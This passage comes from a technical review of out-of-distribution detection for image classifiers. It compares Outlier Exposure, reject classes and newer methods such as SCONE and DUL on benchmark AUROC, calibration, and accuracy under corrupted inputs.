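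The table gives the average AUROC over three training runs. The first four methods after MSP use outliers, and the last three do not.

| Method | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | CIFAR-100: near | CIFAR-100: far | ImageNet-200: near | ImageNet-200: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
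| MCD | 91.0% | 91.0% | 77.1% | 74.7% | 83.6% | 88.9% |
| UDG | 89.9% | 94.1% | 78.0% | 79.6% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| MixOE | 88.7% | 91.9% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 82.6% | 88.3% |
| RotPred | 92.7% | 96.6% | 76.4% | 88.4% | 81.6% | 92.6% |
| LogitNorm | 92.3% | 96.7% | 78.5% | 81.5% | 82.7% | 93.0% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 80.6% | 82.4% | 93.9% |

MCD trains several classifiers with shared features to disagree about outliers, and UDG uses clustering to sort a mixed pool of data. Plain Outlier Exposure did better than MCD, UDG and MixOE in every column. Its weak results on ImageNet-200 therefore do not suggest that a more elaborate use of outliers would have been enough.

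The methods that don't use outliers were stronger competitors. RotPred also trains the network to recognize how far a picture has been rotated, LogitNorm fixes the length of the logit vector, and ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer after training. Outlier Exposure had the highest AUROC on near unknowns with all three sets of known classes. On far unknowns, at least one method without outliers beat it with each set, by seven points with CIFAR-100 and about five with ImageNet-200.

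This suggests that harder unknowns are not the only reason for smaller gains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the choice of training outliers. TIN-597 closely resembles Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets for CIFAR, but not the digits, textures and scenes in the far test sets.

Most of the gain on the near test sets for CIFAR-100 may come from one of them. The gain averaged eight points across CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. If the gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.3 points, as in the 2018 experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, the gain on Tiny ImageNet must have been about 16.

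Taking the outliers and test images from the same source does not always produce such a gain. For ImageNet-200, the outliers and one of the near test sets, SSB-hard, both come from ImageNet, yet the near AUROC rose by only 1.5 points. A CIFAR network can learn to tell CIFAR from ImageNet and use those differences to reject Tiny ImageNet, but an ImageNet-200 network can't reject SSB-hard this way because its known pictures also come from ImageNet.

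Labelling errors in SSB-hard explain only a little of its difficulty. Zhang and colleagues compared the full set with 208 pictures that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein had checked for known objects. With the ordinary ImageNet-200 network, MSP's AUROC was 80.4% on the full set and 82.1% on the checked pictures.

OpenOOD v1.5 includes no outlier training for ImageNet-1K, because Zhang and colleagues found it difficult to collect outliers that do not overlap with the test data. The leading ImageNet-1K entry on the benchmark's 2023 online leaderboard also used no outliers. It combined ASH with AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered versions of each picture. Its AUROC was 82.2% on near unknowns and 96.1% on far ones, compared with 76.0% and 85.2% for MSP on an ordinary network. Comparing a new outlier method only with MSP would therefore overlook gains of about six and eleven points that are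 possible without outliers.

ASH did very well on ImageNet, but it was almost 13 points worse than MSP on CIFAR-10's near unknowns. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best across all datasets, so even choosing a strong baseline can require validation outliers.

### Unsuitable outliers

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* describes Outlier Exposure as nearly perfect on standard CIFAR-10 tests but poor at larger scale. Its larger tests use ResNet-50 networks and the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which divides unknown classes into easy and hard ones. For ImageNet-1K, the unknown classes come from the larger ImageNet collection. For birds, cars and aircraft, the benchmark splits each dataset's classes into known and unknown.

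The paper trained Outlier Exposure with either scene photographs from Places or the Flickr photographs of YFCC-15M. Each cell gives the AUROC on easy and hard unknown classes, with the largest logit as the score:

| Known classes | Ordinary network | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 80.3% / 75.1% | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.4% / 72.6% |
| Birds | 88.3% / 79.3% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 75.2% / 70.3% |
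| Cars | 94.0% / 82.2% | 91.0% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 71.3% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% / 82.6% | 88.4% / 79.2% | 74.2% / 66.6% |

The average of the eight values is 84.1% for the ordinary network, 81.0% with Places and 74.2% with YFCC-15M. (The paper prints slightly lower averages for the two outlier collections, which do not match its individual results.)

Outliers from Places helped slightly with a thousand known classes and did the most harm on the bird dataset, which has only 200 species, known and unknown together. These results do not show that the number of classes or pictures is the problem. The bird classes are much more alike, and training on scenes or general Flickr photographs does not teach a network to tell one species from another.

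The paper attributes the poor results to the distance between the outliers and the unknown inputs. A search of the combined training data found the pictures whose features were closest to those of each test picture. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the closest matches for textures and scenes were outliers, so the network had learned to be uncertain about similar pictures. In the larger tests, the closest matches were not consistently outliers.

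Distance can explain why outliers fail to help, but it less easily explains why YFCC-15M lowered the AUROC by 16 points for both easy and hard aircraft classes. Irrelevant outliers might have left the AUROC unchanged. The Flickr photographs may include many aircraft, cars and birds, so that the network learned to be uncertain about its own known classes. Alternatively, training on outliers may have made the network less sensitive to the fine details that distinguish similar classes. The comparison does not separate these explanations. If the first is right, cleaner outliers might help. If the second is right, a smaller outlier weight or shorter training might help.

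### Reject classes and uniform targets in practice

In the ImageNet tests, a reject class usually performed worse than the entropic loss. Bisgin and colleagues see this as evidence against grouping very different outliers in one part of the feature space, but they note that the two methods weighted the outliers differently.

Outliers had far more weight in training with the entropic loss than with the reject class. For the reject class, Palechor and colleagues balanced the loss so that every class had the same total weight. In P1, all the outliers together therefore counted as much as one breed of dog, or one class in 117. With the entropic loss, each outlier counted as much as each known picture, and outliers made up 37% of the training data. Palechor and colleagues suspected that the balancing had been too drastic, since their reject-class networks remained fairly confident even on the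 outlier classes. These experiments cannot show whether the entropic loss would still be better with equal weights.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* found the opposite ranking for plant diseases. The known data were 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, divided into four diseases and healthy leaves. Its outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a set of pictures that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. The unknown inputs were cars, textures and flowers, and the table gives the AUROC for each:

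| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| WOODS | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% |
| Outlier Exposure, MSP | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy margins | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Reject class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

With the threshold set to accept 95% of the leaves, Outlier Exposure accepted 84.7% of the flowers, while the classifier with a reject class accepted 0.1%. The study treats the reject class as an approximate upper bound because that classifier trains with labelled outliers from the start. But both methods used the same 1,600 outliers, none of which came from the test sets, so extra information about the unknown inputs cannot explain the gap.

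The two networks differed in more than their loss on outliers:

- The reject-class network had a separate yes-or-no output for each class instead of softmax. That change alone, without any outliers, had raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%.
- It started from a network trained on ImageNet. Outlier Exposure started from the finished leaf classifier and used a much lower learning rate, so it had less opportunity to change its features.
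- It used the reject output as its score, while Outlier Exposure used MSP.

A better comparison would train both networks from the same weights, with softmax and the same learning rate. The study did find a reason to keep the learning rate low. When the rate and the outlier weight were too high, Outlier Exposure made the network give all classes nearly equal probabilities for the leaves as well. Training with outliers from the start was unstable with about 10,000 training pictures, although Hendrycks and colleagues had found that it could work even better than fine-tuning.

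The near-perfect result also depends on the choice of test images. Apple leaves are so uniform that almost any other photograph looks different, as was true of house numbers in the 2018 experiments. The test did not include leaves of other plants or apple diseases missing from the training data, which a farmer is more likely to photograph than a car. To simplify the task, the study left out the rarer classes of the original dataset, some of which could have served as near unknowns.

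### Pretrained features without outlier training

The plant study's ordinary classifier was better at recognizing unfamiliar pictures than its MSP results suggested. When the study scored each picture by the distance between its features and those of the five nearest training leaves, the AUROC on flowers was 81%, close to the 82.6% of Outlier Exposure with MSP. The size of the improvement over the ordinary network's MSP is uncertain, because the study reports that result as 58% in its text and 41.5% in its results table. With either figure, the distance score achieved most of Outlier Exposure's improvement without training on outliers. Energy-margin training raised the distance score's AUROC to 98%, which suggests that outliers can still improve the features themselves.

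Pretraining on more varied data could strengthen the baseline further. When Liznerski and colleagues ran one-vs-rest tests on ImageNet classes, CLIP without outliers did better than a classifier trained with outliers. Each test had only one normal class, so the result does not show how CLIP would compare with Outlier Exposure in P2 or P3, where known and unknown breeds are much more alike.

More accurate classifiers are not always better detectors. Zhang and colleagues tested two vision transformers that classified about 81% of ImageNet-1K pictures correctly, compared with 76% for ResNet-50, and found no clear improvement in detection. The ranking of detection scores also changed with the type of network. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, training methods that were good at detecting images from other datasets were generally also good at detecting new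 classes from the same dataset, but CLIP did not fit this pattern, whether it was used without fine-tuning or fully fine-tuned.

CLIP and a ResNet trained with outliers differ in network, pretraining data and use of outliers, so comparing them would not isolate the value of outliers. To do that, both detectors would have to start from the same pretrained model and use the same score, with outliers added to the training of only one. The test would also need unknown classes that are rare or absent in the pretraining data. Otherwise, the pretrained model may already have learned to recognize the objects that the test counts as unknown.

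## What does training on outliers do to accuracy, calibration and changed inputs?

In 2018 experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, fine-tuning with Outlier Exposure barely reduced accuracy on known classes. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified 5.16% of test images before fine-tuning and 5.27% after, a difference of 11 images in 10,000. This was partly because they had chosen an outlier weight that had little effect on accuracy. When they trained the network with outliers from the start, its error fell to 4.26%.

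Accuracy also fell only slightly in later experiments that fine-tuned classifiers on other outliers. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) report drops of at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 points on CIFAR-100.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the labels it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To measure the mismatch, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted predictions by confidence, divided them into groups $B_i$ of about 100, and computed the root mean square (RMS) calibration error:

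$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{n}\big(\text{accuracy}(B_i)-\text{average confidence}(B_i)\big)^2}$$

Half of the $n$ test inputs were known and half unknown, and any label for an unknown input counted as wrong. Before the test, they divided each network's logits by a constant that made its probabilities fit held-out known images as well as possible. The table gives the RMS error in percentage points:

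| Known classes | Ordinary | Ordinary, rescaled | Outlier Exposure | Outlier Exposure, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.3 | 20.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 17.8 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The rescaling corrects for the minimum confidence that softmax allows. With ten classes, the MSP cannot fall below 10%, but confidence on an unknown input should be zero because any label is wrong. Even if every unknown input received exactly 10% and the known inputs were perfectly calibrated, the calibration error would be $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.1^2}$, or 7.1 points. Replacing the MSP with $(\text{MSP}-1/K)/(1-1/K)$ turns 10% into zero. With 100 or 200 classes, the minimum is only 1% or 0.5%, so rescaling hardly matters.

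These results combine confidence on known and unknown inputs, so the whole improvement could come from Outlier Exposure lowering confidence on unknown inputs, without improving calibration on known ones. The paper gives separate calibration errors for fine-tuning (9.50%) and training from the start (6.15%), but these are identical to its false alarm rates for the same two networks and are probably a copying error.

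The result also depends on the share of unknown inputs. Suppose that, in the half-and-half test, an ordinary network gives 90% confidence to nine known inputs for every unknown one, and labels 90% of those known inputs correctly. Any label it gives an unknown input is wrong, so only 81% of all its labels at that confidence are right. If unknown inputs made up 1% of the total, there would be 891 known inputs for every unknown one at that confidence, and 89.9% of the labels would be right, making the network almost perfectly calibrated at that level. No network can be calibrated for every mixture at once, and a user rarely knows the mixture in advance.

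### Accuracy on changed inputs

The 2018 accuracy figures come from test images that look like the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also tested known classes under covariate shift. It compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one in the standard way and one with Outlier Exposure. The Outlier Exposure network used TIN-597 as outliers, with two for every known image in a batch and a weight of 0.5. Both networks trained for 100 epochs, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

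Outlier training improved the detection of most kinds of new class but not of MNIST digits. The accuracy tests used three kinds of changed input:

- STL-9 has photographs of the nine CIFAR-10 classes that also occur in another dataset, STL-10.
- CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, but most of its pictures come from ImageNet.
- CIFAR-10-C consists of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression.

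The paper reports that Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% across these datasets. It also lowered accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images, whereas training with outliers from the start had raised it in a 2018 experiment. The two experiments used different networks and outliers, so the 2018 improvement does not hold in general.

The source of the outliers may explain part of the loss. TIN-597, STL-10 and most of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet. A network that learned to recognize outliers by the look of ImageNet pictures would also treat an ImageNet picture of a known class as an outlier. This cannot explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose pictures come from CIFAR-10.

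Low confidence alone would not reduce accuracy either, because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability. The ideal solution of the uniform-target loss keeps the classes in the same order unless an input occurs only among the outliers. The real network must therefore have changed in a way that gave the wrong class the highest probability.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues found a similar loss after fine-tuning, using test images with added Gaussian noise. The last column gives the FPR95, as the share of unknown inputs accepted:

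| Known classes | Training outliers | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Unknown inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 95.9% | 80.5% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 81.0% | 56.0% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 80.2% | 45.5% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 80.2% | 46.3% | 26.9% |
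| ImageNet-200 | none | 85.2% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | the other 800 classes | 84.9% | 74.8% | 53.6% |

Accuracy on clean images does not show the loss on noisy ones. With ImageNet-RC as the outliers, the CIFAR-10 network lost less than a tenth of a point of accuracy on clean images but almost 15 points on noisy ones. On ImageNet-200, outlier training caused no such loss, but it also did little to improve detection.

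A smaller outlier weight reduces the damage. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Outlier Exposure with the usual weight of 0.5 raised the error on noisy images from 9.6% to 18.5% and lowered the share of unknown inputs accepted from 35.2% to 5.6%. With a thousandth of that weight, the error was 13.6% and the share accepted 8.4%. The tiny weight thus gave about nine tenths of the improvement in detection for less than half of the harm. (The error rates in this experiment don't match those in the main comparison, although the paper describes the settings as the same, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values.)

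Zhang, Feng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the cross-entropy for changed known inputs:

$$\text{loss on changed inputs} \;\ge\; C - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}}\sqrt{2\big(H(U;p)-\log K\big)} - 2d$$

As the outputs on unknown inputs approach uniform, the square root goes to zero and the bound rises. They call this the "sensitive-robust dilemma". The bound is informative only if $d$ is small, and $d$ is large if two networks of the same design can agree on unknown inputs but disagree on changed known ones. With ten classes and unambiguous labels, the formula for $C$ in their proof gives at most 0.8, so the bound falls below zero once $d$ exceeds 0.4. They argue that $d$ should be limited because some unknown inputs closely resemble known ones, but it may well exceed 0.4 for a flexible network that can tell a deer from a noisy picture of a car. The bound also concerns cross-entropy,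 which can be high even when every predicted label is right. The measured losses are therefore much stronger evidence than the theorem.

### The wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* treats the lost accuracy as one symptom of a deeper mismatch. A classifier's uncertainty concerns which known class an input belongs to. OOD detection asks whether the input comes from a different distribution. The paper argues that these are different questions, and gives examples where the answers diverge in each direction:

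- Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes. Classifiers are often uncertain about them, although they are in-distribution. When the paper compared such photographs with pictures of unknown classes, scores based on the logits had an AUROC of only about 60%.
- A small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks. Nothing in its training required features that separate dogs from trucks.

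Scores based on features can also fail for the second reason. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and a score based on the distance between features detected the dogs with an AUROC of 54%.

The paper argues that Outlier Exposure does not fix this, because the network can still answer only with known classes, and the features that distinguish one set of outliers often fail on another. A reject class adds an answer for unknown inputs, but the paper concludes from its experiment with keyboards and porcupines that this works only when those inputs are similar to the training outliers. *Position* (2026), which argues that predictive uncertainty is not enough, cites this argument in support of a unified treatment of distribution shifts.

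This objection applies fully to networks trained only on known inputs, but only partly to Outlier Exposure. According to the paper, a detector should estimate the probability that an input is out-of-distribution, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to $p(x|\text{OOD})/p(x)$. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that outlier training does estimate a ratio of this kind. If the automobile and truck network had dogs among its outliers, the loss would reward features that separate dogs from trucks.

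The MSP still mixes this ratio with uncertainty about the class, which a reject class avoids. The ratio also depends on the chosen outliers, so a comparison with TIN-597 may be of little use for handwritten digits. The paper recommends estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but that estimate also depends on the chosen outliers.

An ideal detector of distribution shift would flag a noisy picture of a car, because the picture comes from a different distribution, even if the classifier labelled it correctly. Perfect detection would therefore not settle what to do with changed inputs, and the paper urges researchers to choose deliberately between detecting them and classifying them.

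### Methods that pursue both goals

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) tries to combine detection of new classes with accuracy on changed inputs. Its method, SCONE, extends WOODS and, like WOODS, learns from an unlabelled mixture. In the main test, the mixture was 40% clean CIFAR-10 images, 50% noisy CIFAR-10 images and 10% images from new classes. WOODS flags as much of the mixture as it can, so its boundary ends up close to the clean images and the noisy ones fall on the wrong side. SCONE also requires the labelled images to have an energy below a negative margin $\eta$, which moves the boundary away from those images.

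The table gives the results with house numbers as the unknown inputs:

| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, energy score | 94.8% | 75.1% | 35.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.7% | 37.6% | 0.8% |
| WOODS | 94.9% | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| SCONE, $\eta=-10$ | 94.7% | 84.7% | 10.9% |

Half of the supposed outliers used for Outlier Exposure here were noisy pictures of known classes, so its low accuracy is not a fair estimate of how much accuracy it usually loses. SCONE's success depends on the same pictures. When the mixture contained none, SCONE scored 76.5% on noisy images and WOODS scored 76.4%. The mixture also included pictures from the same source as the unknown test inputs. SCONE therefore suits a system that can collect both noisy known inputs and unknown inputs in use before it has to handle them. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends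 this setting to data that change over time.

Bai and colleagues support the margin with a proof for two classes. If the difference between the two logits can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance in feature space, and every changed input lies within a distance $\delta$ of a known input of its class, then a margin below $-\log 2 - L\delta/2$ guarantees that the network labels all changed inputs correctly and accepts them. Only the guarantee of correct labels is informative, because the simplified network in the proof accepts every input. The proof sets one logit to the negative of the other, which keeps the energy at or below $-\log 2$, and the detector rejects only inputs with positive energy.

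Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, does not need changed inputs in training. Its network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities, instead of a single set of probabilities. For two classes, the parameters (90, 10) and (9, 1) both give average probabilities of 90% and 10%, but the second distribution is much more spread out. The detector uses this spread, while the classifier uses the average probabilities. DUL fine-tunes the network to increase the spread on outliers and penalizes changes in the average probabilities.

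With CIFAR-10, DUL kept accuracy on noisy images at about 88% whether the outliers came from ImageNet-RC or TIN-597, slightly above the ordinary network's accuracy. It accepted 5.9% of unknown inputs with ImageNet-RC and 6.9% with TIN-597. With CIFAR-100, accuracy on noisy images was about the same as without outliers, and DUL accepted 12.5% of unknown inputs with ImageNet-RC and 23.3% with TIN-597. On ImageNet-200, it accepted 49.1%, a modest improvement on Outlier Exposure's 53.6%.

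Adding DUL's penalty on changed probabilities to other losses helps show where the conflict comes from. With energy margins, the penalty raised noisy accuracy from 79.0% to 87.5%, while the share of unknown inputs accepted rose only from 3.6% to 6.2%. With Outlier Exposure, it raised noisy accuracy from 72.6% to 87.4%, but the share accepted rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. Outlier Exposure's uniform target requires the class probabilities on outliers to change, which the penalty discourages.

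These accuracy figures count a label as correct even if the detector would have rejected the image. DUL's uncertainty score rose steadily as the researchers added noise to CIFAR-10 images, so the complete system may reject many images that its classifier labels correctly. A full-spectrum test measures this by counting changed inputs from known classes as in-distribution. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes such a test, and also found that several methods that adjust a trained network's activations preserved its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. These methods avoid the drawbacks of training on outliers but also miss any benefit from it.

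### When to reject a known object

Whether rejecting an image is a mistake depends on how likely the label is to be wrong and how bad a wrong label would be. In tests by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 5% of images with altered brightness and 53% of those with CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise. Suppose a wrong label is five times as bad as a rejection. Labelling an image is then, on average, about 0.25 times as bad as rejecting it under altered brightness and 2.7 times as bad under noise. The system should label the first kind and reject the second, although a full-spectrum test counts rejecting either kind as an error. If a wrong label were only one and a half times as bad as a rejection, the system should label both.

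Whether a classifier should accept a changed input also depends on what the system is for. A program that reads postcodes should accept a typed 7 even if it learned from handwritten ones. A program that sorts pictures should recognize a cartoon of a car, but a self-driving car should not treat a car painted on a wall as traffic, even though the label "car" is correct there too.

In medicine, rejecting a changed input is often safer than classifying it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) count skin photographs with ink marks as out-of-distribution because the marks make the classifier less reliable, even though the lesion still belongs to a known class. They tested 40 detection methods, including Outlier Exposure with CIFAR-10 pictures as the outliers. Most methods did worse when the mark's colour differed from the lesion's.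 One score based on feature distances had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black.

Small changes are also hard to detect in ordinary photographs. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) used changed versions of ImageNet to test detectors that need no retraining. They performed close to chance on small changes, and most reached an AUROC of only 74% to 76% on larger ones. If a particular change, such as ink on a skin photograph, makes labels unsafe, a separate check for that change may be more reliable than a general detector.
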